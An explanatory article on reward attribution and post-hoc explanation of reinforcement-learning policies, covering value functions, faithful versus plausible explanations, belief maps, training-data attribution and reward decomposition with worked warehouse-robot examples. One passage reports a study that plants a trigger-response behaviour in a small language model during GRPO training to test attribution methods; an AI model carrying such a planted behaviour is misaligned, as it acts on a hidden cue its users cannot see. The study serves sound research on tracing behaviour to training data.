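# Reward attribution and post-hoc explanation of reinforcement-learning policies

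## Policies, returns and what counts as a faithful explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment changes and returns a number, the reward, which measures how good the immediate result was. Over many attempts, and without being given the correct actions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, controllers for robots and other physical systems, and large language models that solve mathematical problems.

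In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. Anyone with access to the network can compute which action it picks in a given situation, but cannot read the reason for that choice from its parameters. Research in explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply that reason. One part of the field, reward attribution, divides the reward an agent earned, or expects to earn, among the types of reward, moments, actions and features of the situation that produced it.

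### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a warehouse robot might consist of its position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel. The robot takes an action, receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end such as a delivery or a crash.

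Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the sum of these discounted rewards is the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the robot leaves the dock, crosses a corridor and hands over a parcel, receiving rewards of 0, 0 and 10 for the three steps. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The return from the second step is 9, and from the third it is 10. An analyst dividing "the return" among its causes therefore has to specify the starting step, because the total to be divided depends on it.

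A policy may prescribe one action for each state or give a probability to each available action. Because the policy or the environment can be random, the same state can lead to different returns on different runs, and value functions average over these returns. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the advantage as Q(s, a) − V(s). *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) explains that the advantage shows whether an action is better or worse than the average action the policy takes in that state.

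If the robot can also take a ramp that is one step longer, the ramp's return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. For a policy that takes the corridor 80% of the time, V at the dock is 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 7.29, or about 7.94. The corridor's advantage is then about +0.16 and the ramp's about −0.65. These advantages are measured relative to the policy's expected return, so they can change when the policy changes. If further training makes the robot take the corridor every time, V rises to 8.1 and the corridor's advantage drops to zero, even though the corridor's return is still 8.1.

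### The network that acts and the network that estimates

Not every agent consults a value function when it acts, and this matters a good deal for what an explanation can be about.

Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, learns action values and nothing else. After each step it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

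Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the delivery robot starts with every estimate at zero and α at 0.5, and travels down the corridor repeatedly. After the first episode, only the last step has a positive value, 5. The middle step reaches 2.25 after the second episode, and the first step reaches about 1.01 after the third. The trained agent picks the action with the highest Q, but during training it also has to try other actions to discover better ones. The value function determines how this kind of agent behaves, so explaining why Q is higher for the corridor than for the ramp also explains why the robot takes the corridor.

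Proximal policy optimization (PPO), by contrast, uses a value function only during training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which the agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability too far in one round. The advantage estimates are built from r + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which one step turned out better than the value function's estimate. The policy network alone produces the actions, so an engineer could delete the value network after training without changing them. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* explains that methods of this family may use a value function to learn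 the policy but do not need one to select actions.

An explanation of a PPO agent's value network is thus an explanation of an estimate, and whether it also helps explain the agent's choices is an empirical question. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) examines this question for the actor (the policy network) and the critic (the value network). It illustrates the problem with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts, earns more for correct calls, and ends the episode early if it accepts a defective part. The best achievable value depends on how many parts are still to come, whereas the right action depends on whether the current part is defective. An agent with only the information that an ideal, maximally compressed critic needs could do no better than reject every part,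 which keeps the episode from ending early.

Their experiments on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with many generated levels, show the same division in trained networks. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share their early layers with agents whose actor and critic are separate, and measured how much information each network's internal features carried. Separation gave the critic 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor 20% less. It gave the actor 23% more information about which action was taken between two consecutive observations, and the critic 48% less.

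The split is not complete, though. Information about state value rose in both networks, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. Garcin and colleagues attribute the actor's gain mainly to the data, because the critic's estimates steer the policy during training towards situations rich in value information. Since the critic influences the policy in this way, a picture of what the critic responds to may suggest hypotheses about the agent's behaviour, but it cannot confirm them.

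A critic can also predict the return itself poorly. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on mathematics problems, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the only reward comes at the end for a correct answer. At intermediate points, they had the same policy finish the answer several times and used the share of correct answers as a reference value. This share often jumped between neighbouring points in a response while the critic's prediction hardly changed, and in some cases the prediction changed in the opposite direction. They chose which individual responses to plot based on their large jumps, but the pooled comparison of neighbouring points shows the same mismatch. The mismatch also appeared in FrozenLake, a small grid maze with holes, and grew worse as they enlarged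 the maze.

Their explanation is partly arithmetical. In this set-up every position in a response has the same training target, the final outcome R, so the critic's average squared error over the response equals the squared gap between its mean prediction and R, plus the variance of its predictions. If a correct response (R = 1) gets predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the error is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31, while a critic that outputs 0.5 throughout gets 0.25. Over enough responses squared error is still lowest at the true values, so the variance term encourages flat predictions but does not make them inevitable. The other cause they identify is the similarity of neighbouring states, which differ by one token and produce nearly identical updates. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated points per response, its error against the reference values fell by 36% at 30% of the way through,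 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find the decisive moment of an episode by reading a standard PPO critic, which tends to smooth away sharp changes.

### Credit during training and attribution afterwards

The question of which actions deserve credit for a reward comes up twice, first during training, where it is called the credit assignment problem. The algorithm must determine which action probabilities to raise when a reward arrives many steps after the decisions that led to it. The slow spread of the parcel reward back through the robot's Q-values is one solution, and PPO's advantage estimates are another. A solution succeeds if it improves the policy.

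Fairly coarse credit can pass that test. GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, has no critic, and Li and colleagues note that methods of its kind compute advantages from complete responses and distinguish little among the states within each one. Useful and useless steps in the same correct answer therefore get about the same credit. Training can still succeed because, over many responses, useful steps appear more often in the successful ones. But the training signal does not show which step earned the reward in a particular answer.

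Attribution after training is meant to explain the behaviour or return of a fixed policy. Its numbers must be accurate for the particular case being explained, not just useful on average. Advantages logged during training are also doubtful evidence here, because the algorithm computed them for earlier versions of the policy. Some computations serve both training and attribution. Li and colleagues used repeated continuations from a fixed state as a diagnostic, and VinePPO uses them to compute its training signal. They need no critic, but each state examined requires new runs, which take more compute as episodes lengthen.

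### Post-hoc, local and global

An engineer can avoid the need for post-hoc explanation by choosing a policy that people can read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the example of a small decision tree for CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each branch tests one measurement and each leaf specifies an action, so the tree is interpretable by design and serves as its own explanation. An analyst produces a post-hoc explanation after training, by perturbing the inputs, rerunning episodes or fitting additional models. The original policy still chooses the actions, and its network remains as opaque as before.

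Surrogate policies fall between the two. A surrogate is a readable model, often a decision tree, that an engineer trains to imitate the opaque policy. If it replaces the network, the system becomes interpretable by design, usually with some change in behaviour. If the network still chooses the actions, the surrogate is evidence about it only where the two agree. The terminology is not settled. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, sorts the literature into interpretable agents, intrinsic explainability and post-hoc explainability, while Saulières uses "intrinsic" for policies that are interpretable by design.

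Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision or episode, such as why the robot took the ramp at 10:42. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, such as that the robot tends to take the ramp when its battery is low. Analysts often build global explanations from local ones by averaging feature scores over whole episodes, which can hide rare decisions that follow a different logic.

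The field has grown quickly and unevenly. Bekkemoen found 189 studies, nearly all published after 2017. Saulières's survey, published in October 2026, reviews more than 250 papers from up to 2024. It classes 176 works as explaining the policy, 90 as explaining single actions and only 13 as explaining a sequence of interactions. Reward is a minor theme in this literature. Ten of the action-level works explain a choice by the reward the agent expects from it, and eight of those ten split the reward into named types. Four of the sequence-level works look for the elements of an episode that mattered most to the result.

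### Faithful and merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of systems that train a text generator on explanations written by humans. The generator learns to write explanations like a person's, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

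A warehouse robot might slow down as a worker crosses its path, while a display reads "slowed for pedestrian". If workers crossed only at yellow floor stripes during training, and the policy learned to slow for the stripes, this explanation is unfaithful even though observers find it plausible. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone crosses where there are no stripes, because the robot may not slow down.

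In reinforcement learning, whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is supposed to explain, a complication that the original definition, written for language processing, did not have to address. A worker was there, so slowing down did spare the robot a collision penalty. "Pedestrian" is therefore a correct explanation of the return, but a wrong one of the action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and argues that earlier work often confused them.

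Researchers also can't look up the true process and compare an explanation with it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, in which researchers rely on proxies, such as deliberate changes to the input, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Human approval is a weak substitute. Saulières counts user studies in 55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field, and argues that every method should undergo one. Such studies are useful for showing whether people understand an explanation and can use it, but they don't establish that it is faithful. Participants who watched the robot brake for a worker would have rated "slowed for pedestrian" highly whether or not it was the policy's actual reason.

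## Choosing the question and checking what can be recovered after training

Someone who asks why the warehouse robot slowed down could be asking why the network chose that action, how slowing affected the return, or what the value network estimated at that moment. An analyst has to decide which question to answer before picking a method, because the answers can differ and require different access to the system. Some answers also depend on information that the network no longer contains after training.

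### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A behaviour explanation accounts for the probability a policy gives an action in a particular state. An outcome explanation accounts for the average return the agent actually gets from that state as a result of how it acts there. A prediction explanation accounts for an estimate of that return, which may come from the agent's value function or an outside observer.

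Beechey and colleagues distinguish the three using the example of a self-driving car that navigates by road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. Each move subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10. At the first junction, the sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the car turns right. Turning left would have led to the destination by an equally long route, so the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, the sign points left and reads 2 miles. Turning left gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1.

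The first sign explains the car's behaviour, since the car turned right because of it. It does not explain the outcome, because the return would still be 8 if someone painted over the sign and the car turned at random. The sign does affect predictions of the return. An observer who cannot see it would guess 8.5, the average over the two junctions, and would lower the guess to 8 after reading it. The direction and the distance therefore each get a credit of −0.25, although neither lowers the car's return.

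Suppose the city can afford to maintain only one of the two signs. It should choose the second, because a random turn at the second junction would cut the expected return there from 9 to 4. The city could learn this only from an outcome explanation, since a behaviour explanation gives both signs equal importance.

Prediction explanations can mislead in the other direction. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent playing noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every position has a value of zero. In one position, the agent must block a line or lose. The outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks in that line. The prediction explanation gives every square zero because the result never varies, so no square helps predict it. An analyst who applied a feature-attribution method to the value function and took the result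 to show what mattered in this position would conclude that nothing did. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of revealing the features, never explained outcomes.

### Matching the question to the available access

The minimum is query access, which lets an analyst give the policy a state and read off the action or its probability. Access to the policy's weights also lets the analyst compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Other questions require the value function, a simulator that can restart from a saved state, separate records of each type of reward, or logs of the training run.

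| Question | Target | Method family | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Behaviour | Change or hide parts of the input and measure the change in action probabilities; or compute gradients | Queries; policy weights for gradients |
| Why this estimate of the return? | Prediction | The same techniques, applied to the value function | Value function |
| Which step lost the episode? | Outcome | Change the action at one step and rerun the rest | Queries and a simulator |
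| Which reward type drove the choice? | Prediction, and behaviour if the agent acts on its values | Learn a separate value function for each reward type | Reward components, with the training run or new episodes to learn from |
| What will happen next under this policy? | Outcome | Run the policy forward many times | Queries and a simulator |
| What did the agent expect to happen? | Prediction | Record expected future states or rewards while the values are being learned | A modified training run, or a complete log of it in order |
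| Which training data caused this? | Behaviour or outcome | Compare the gradients of training examples with the gradient of a target; retrain without the suspect data | Training logs and policy weights from during training |

An outside auditor with query access can work only on the first question. A log of one failed episode is not enough to find the step that caused the failure, because it does not record what other actions would have led to. The rows for reward types and expectations need particular care with PPO agents, which choose actions without using a value function.

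Simulating the policy shows what it will do from now on, which answers only one of the two rows about the future. The other row is about what the agent "expected", which here means only the later states whose rewards went into its value estimates during training.

### Why values alone do not identify a future

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call those later states the agent's intended outcome and argue that no general post-hoc method can recover them. Their proof uses a short chain of decisions without discounting. From the start, one action leads to an upper state and another to a lower state, and neither action earns a reward. In each of these states, the better action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 1. Both routes are therefore worth 2, and so is the start, so its value does not show which route the agent expects to take.

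The example depends on a tie between two best routes, and Yau and colleagues state their theorem for environments with more than one optimal policy. A different construction avoids the tie, since ties may be rare. It also shows what the map adds to knowing which action the agent picked, since someone with both might be able to work out the rest.

Take two warehouses. In each, the robot starts at the dock and can either go or stay. Staying ends the episode with no reward. Going takes the robot to an aisle, where it delivers its parcel for a reward of 10. In warehouse A, "go" leads to the north aisle, which is empty. In warehouse B, it leads to the south aisle, which crosses a staff walkway. Some training episodes begin in each aisle, so the robot learns values for both. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning converges to these numbers:

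| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Q(dock, go) | 9 | 9 |
| Q(dock, stay) | 0 | 0 |
| Q(north aisle, deliver) | 10 | 10 |
| Q(south aisle, deliver) | 10 | 10 |
| Where "go" leads | North aisle | South aisle |

Suppose a method takes a finished table of Q-values and returns the places the robot expects to pass through after "go". The right answer is the north aisle for warehouse A and the south aisle for warehouse B. But the two Q-tables are identical, so the method must return the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. This happens because a Q-value adds up future rewards and discards the states in which they occur. A tie between actions is not the cause, since going is the single best action at the dock in each warehouse.

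This rules out any method whose only input is the learned values. Other post-hoc methods may still work, although Yau and colleagues word their conclusion broadly enough to exclude them. For example, an analyst with a simulator can put the robot at the dock and watch where it goes.

Even so, the simulator's outcomes may differ from those reflected in the agent's estimates. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its estimates gave too much weight to going bust after drawing another card, so it stopped drawing early. Running that agent in the simulator gives the real odds of going bust, not the distorted odds in the training data that made it cautious.

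### Recording expected states during training

Their remedy is to store the missing information while the values are being learned. Alongside each Q-value, the training program keeps a belief map, written H(s, a), which holds the discounted number of future visits to every state-action pair. It updates the map whenever it updates Q:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a))

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The rule is the Q-learning update with this map in place of the reward.

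In warehouse A, with α = 0.5 and everything starting at zero, two trips from the dock bring Q(dock, go) to 2.25. The map for the same pair then holds 0.75 at "dock, go" and 0.225 at "north aisle, deliver". Multiplying these entries by their rewards, 0 and 10, and adding the results gives 2.25 again. After long training, the entries approach 1 and 0.9, and the total approaches 9. In warehouse B, the 0.9 is at the south aisle instead, so the maps differ even though the Q-values are the same.

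Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this agreement always holds for tables. The map and the Q-values both start at zero, so they agree. Each update moves both by the same fraction towards a target. If they agreed before the update, the map's target multiplied by the rewards equals the Q-value's target, so they still agree afterwards.

The proof requires the state and action to determine the reward. They do not in blackjack, where the result depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The proof's first step fails for neural networks because they start from random weights. A belief map learned by a network is therefore approximate and can attribute the wrong expectation to an agent, as Yau and colleagues acknowledge.

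An environment with N state-action pairs needs N Q-values but N² map entries. For CartPole, Yau and colleagues divided the states into 162 bins with two actions each, which makes 324 Q-values and 104,976 map entries. The layer sizes they list for their neural-network version give about 68,000 parameters for the Q-network and 4 million for the network that learns the map. They consider the method best suited to problems small enough for tables, and suggest mapping a short list of human concepts instead of every state.

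An engineer also has to decide on all this before training begins, or else keep every transition in order so that a program can repeat the updates and build the map later.

Two related methods record less information or different information. The successor representation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines as the expected discounted number of visits to each state under a given policy, can be learned by running a finished policy. It would distinguish the two warehouses, but it describes where the policy goes, which may not match what its Q-values were learned from. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) changes the value estimator to predict each of the next N rewards separately, which shows when the agent expects a reward. However, the forecast would be 0 followed by 10 in both warehouses,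 so it would not distinguish them.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

A belief map pools the agent's training experience without recording what each episode contributed. A developer who discovers an unwanted behaviour may want this information to find the episodes that produced it, and then remove them or correct the reward.

For a model trained on a fixed dataset, the influence of one example has a fairly clear meaning. It is the difference between the original model and one retrained without that example. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, so skipping one update would change how it acts and what data it collects afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define the effect of removing an experience. In replay, the altered learner trains on the later data recorded in the original run. Under intervention, it collects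 new data from that point on.

A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the robot starts with reward estimates of 6 for the ramp and 5 for the corridor. It always takes the route with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it receives. The corridor always gives a reward of 10. The ramp gives 8 when clear and 0 when blocked, and it is blocked half the time. On its first trip, the robot finds the ramp blocked, and its estimate for the ramp falls to 3. It takes the corridor next, raises that estimate to 7.5, and ends training with a policy that has an expected reward of 10 per trip.

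Under replay, if the first update is deleted, the ramp's estimate stays at 6, but the recorded corridor trip still raises the corridor's estimate to 7.5, so the robot still chooses the corridor. Under intervention, the robot would return to the ramp for its second trip. If it found the ramp clear, the ramp's estimate would rise to 7 and the robot would settle on the ramp, which is worth only 4 on average. If it found the ramp blocked, it would switch to the corridor. Averaged over these two cases, the final policy would be worth 7, so the first trip contributed 3 points under intervention and nothing under replay.

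Rege proves that the two can even have opposite signs, in a problem with just two actions and two rounds. Rege also proves, with an argument like the warehouse one, that two environments can have the same probability for every later sequence of data, and the same resulting altered learner after each sequence, yet differ in the effect of intervention. Replay doesn't account for how the incoming data would shift as the learner changed.

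An analyst can in principle estimate this from logs if the learner affects later data only through its actions, and the analyst knows the learner's update rule and action probabilities. The analyst then reweights each recorded sequence by how much more or less likely the altered policy would have made it, provided the original policy could have produced every relevant sequence. The gap between replay and intervention is also small when the learning rate is small and no action's probability is close to 0 or 1.

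Practical methods mostly rely on gradients. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider only a single round of PPO, during which the batch of data is fixed. They score each record by whether its update pushes the network's parameters in a direction that would also raise a chosen target. The target can be the log-probability of an action, for questions about behaviour, or a stand-in for the return built from advantage estimates. They acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

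In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the effect of a record through later rounds and found that some records in a lunar-landing game looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. They also compared their scores with the results of retraining over two rounds on two simulated robots. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient score. Despite this improvement, the scores are still a weak guide to what removing data would do.

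In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) applied one-round scores when post-training five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each round a model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, making 512 episodes. The researchers compared each episode's gradient with the gradient that would make the model more likely to write the human-preferred solutions in a validation set. They discarded episodes with negative scores and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores.

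On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 40.3% with ordinary PPO to 46.1%, and the largest model's rose from 55.7% to 68.3%. Improvements were statistically significant in 36 of 45 settings. Discarding half the episodes at random gave worse results. Scoring took 0.12 seconds per episode, or about a minute per batch. Among episodes with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained flawed or missing reasoning, according to GPT-4o labels that matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases.

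These gains are good evidence that the scores help select training data. Finding the cause of a particular behaviour is a harder test, because a filter can be wrong about many individual episodes and still improve the average. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) ran such a test by planting a behaviour with a known cause. After a short warm-up on examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO received a bonus for answering one nonsense word with another, but only on some responses early in training. An attribution method should rank those responses highest.

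Gradient methods aimed at the planted behaviour reached a precision of about 0.4, compared with 0.09 by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone did as well or better in two of three training runs. GRPO learns only from groups of responses whose rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients marked the training steps where the bonus was active, but they did not separate the responses responsible for the behaviour from others in the same step.

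When Nautiyal scored newly generated responses one by one, the results varied between samples. In one model, the method ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time, but on a fresh sample from the same model this fell to 53%, close to chance. Retraining gave clearer results, though each check requires another training run. In an earlier, closely matched set of three runs, removing the rewarded responses and training again cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect.

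## Splitting expected return by type of reward and by time

A Q-value doesn't reveal the route an agent will take, and it adds together rewards of different kinds that arrive at different times. If the warehouse robot's Q-values are 3 for the corridor and 2 for the ramp, an analyst can see that the robot prefers the corridor, but not whether that preference comes from deliveries, battery charge or the penalty for getting close to people. Reward decomposition splits the Q-value by type of reward, and temporal decomposition does so by time step.

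### One value function for each type of reward

Designers usually write a reward function as a sum of terms, one for each thing they want to encourage or discourage, and the agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition, the training program instead receives a vector at each step, with one entry r_c for each reward type c, and learns a separate action-value function Q_c for each entry. In deep reinforcement learning, these functions are often the output branches, or heads, of one network with shared early layers.

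Q_c(s, a) is an action value that counts only rewards of type c. Every Q_c refers to the same policy, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This holds because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the reward types are correlated. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

The technique was used to design and train agents before it was used to explain them. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used it to coordinate several subagents with separate reward functions. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to speed up learning, since the value of a single reward type often depends on only a few features of the state. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward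 Decomposition*, then used the values of the separate reward types to explain an agent's choices, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, refined their definitions. The basic form has changed little since, and a survey of methods for wireless networks, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), still presents the 2019 version.

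### Comparing two actions

Suppose the robot's two routes have these parts:

| Reward type | Corridor | Ramp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Battery charge | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Closeness to people | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The three differences form a reward difference explanation, or RDX. The robot chooses the corridor because the expected return from deliveries is 4 points higher there, which outweighs the expected loss of 2 points on battery charge and 1 on closeness to people.

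Some reward functions have ten or more types of reward, which makes an RDX hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, shortens it. In the version by Juozapaitis and colleagues, the program first adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 2 + 1 = 3. It can then find the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds this total by adding advantages from the largest down. Deliveries alone contribute 4, so the positive part of the MSX contains only deliveries.

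The negative part is meant to show why every advantage in the positive part is necessary. The program adds up the positive part without its smallest advantage, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs this sum. In the table, deliveries are the only advantage in the positive part, so the sum is zero and a single disadvantage is enough. The rule for breaking ties selects the larger one, battery charge. The negative part is more informative when the positive part has several members. With differences of 3, 2 and −4, removing the 2 leaves only 3, which is outweighed by the disadvantage of 4. The −4 therefore goes into the negative part, showing that both advantages are needed. If the chosen action is at least as good on every type, both parts are empty.

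Erwig and colleagues tested how short these explanations are in a game where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit from a grid while avoiding lightning. The game had nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one state the agent preferred moving right to moving up, and the MSX had to include three fruits, worth 0.22 together, to outweigh disadvantages of 0.20. One fruit was enough to explain why right was better than left. For the vast majority of action pairs, the MSX contained a single reward type.

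Differences matter more than the heights of the original bars, because a reward the agent will collect whatever it does cannot explain its choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends this point to continuous actions such as engine thrust, where there is no short list of alternatives to compare. Its influence score measures how much each component's value changes when the action changes slightly. A component with a high value has almost no influence if that value is nearly the same for every action. In one episode of a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence almost throughout. The penalty for falling had more influence when the walker was about to drop into a pit and when it reached an obstacle it could not pass.

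### Bars that promise rewards the agent cannot collect

An RDX or MSX explains only a difference between estimates, and the way the heads are trained can make those estimates wrong. The most important error occurs when each head is trained as if the agent will choose its later actions to maximize that head's type of reward alone.

Suppose the robot is one step away from a fork and future rewards are not discounted. Turning left earns 6 points for a delivery, turning right earns 8 points for charging, and either turn ends the episode. In the architecture of van Seijen and colleagues, each head runs Q-learning on its own reward, which computes values as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that reward. The delivery head therefore learns a value of 6, based on a left turn, and the charging head learns 8, based on a right turn. The bars show 6 and 8, for a total of 14. But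 the robot can turn only one way. It will turn right, because 8 is more than 6, and collect 0 for delivery and 8 for charging.

This can also make the robot act badly. If it could stop before the fork and earn 10, it would still go on, because the predicted return of 14 is higher, and it would end up with 8. The error tends to be an overestimate, because the sum of each head's best case is never lower than the best total from a single action.

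The correction is to make every head use the action that the whole agent would take. The program adds up the heads in the next state s′, finds the action a⁺ with the highest total, and uses that action in every update:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α(r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a))

At the fork, a⁺ is a right turn for both heads, so their values become 0 and 8. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this rule decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. They prove that when the Q-values are stored in tables, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each Q_c converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. Roughly, the total converges as in ordinary Q-learning, and after that each head only estimates the expected return from one type of reward under a fixed policy.

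They also compared the two rules in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster, where they could calculate the correct parts exactly. The drQ agent's estimates were almost exactly right, while the agent with separately trained heads had large errors and failed to learn a good policy. In the cell directly below the treasure, this second agent walked into a wall until the episode ran out. Its bars showed that the gold head gave extra credit to every move except taking the treasure, which would end the episode. The head's values for the other moves were calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold afterwards.

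Those bars correctly explained the agent's behaviour, because it chose by adding up these numbers, even though the gold they forecast never came. An analyst debugging such an agent can learn a lot from its bars, provided the analyst doesn't treat them as a forecast of its reward.

Sarsa, another learning algorithm, also avoids the conflict between heads, because it updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next, so all the heads share the same action. Russell and Zimdars found that this gave a globally optimal policy, whereas separate Q-learning did not. But the agent sometimes acts at random during training to explore, so its bars include reward lost to random mistakes that it no longer makes after training. Reducing exploration does not solve this, because an RDX also needs good estimates for the actions that the agent normally avoids.

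The heads of a neural network can give inaccurate estimates even with the right update rule. MacGlashan and colleagues found that an agent's estimates for a crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, although a penalty can never add points. This error would not have been visible in a single total, so checking the sign of each component's estimate is an easy first test.

### When the rewards will arrive

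Two actions can have similar values for quite different reasons even if there is only one type of reward. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. Split by time step, the difference is obvious:

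| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes pay 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because some of the points arrive sooner.

To learn these numbers, Towers and colleagues give the network N + 1 outputs for each action, one for the discounted reward at each of the next N steps and a last one for all later rewards. The training target for the first output is the reward just received. The target for the second is the next state's first output multiplied by the discount factor, and so on. As in drQ, all the targets assume that the next action is the one with the highest total. Training the network only on the sum of its outputs did not work, which is unsurprising because many different splits have the same sum.

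They tried the method on Atari games with N = 40. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the time it needs between successful shots. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared the agent's reward forecasts for firing and for doing nothing. The forecast for firing had a reward slightly earlier, after which the two forecasts converged, so waiting would have delayed the reward without losing it.

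A forecast of this kind can leave much of the value unexplained. The Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99. If rewards arrived at a constant rate forever, about 67% of the Q-value (0.99⁴⁰) would come from beyond the fortieth step and be included in the last output. Grouping several steps into each output extends the forecast but makes the timing less precise.

### Splitting the return of an agent that is already trained

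A learned Q-value no longer contains these parts or the agent's route. There are three alternatives for agents that are already trained.

Towers and colleagues retrained their agents, first on the original agent's stored experience and then by playing, with an extra training term that kept the new agent's choices close to the original's. This took about seven hours on one graphics processor. In one reported set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals, so the method need not harm performance. However, the 13% higher score in Ms. Pacman shows that the new agent is not the same as the original. Its forecasts explain its own decisions, so an analyst using them to investigate something the original did would first have to check that the two act alike in the relevant states.

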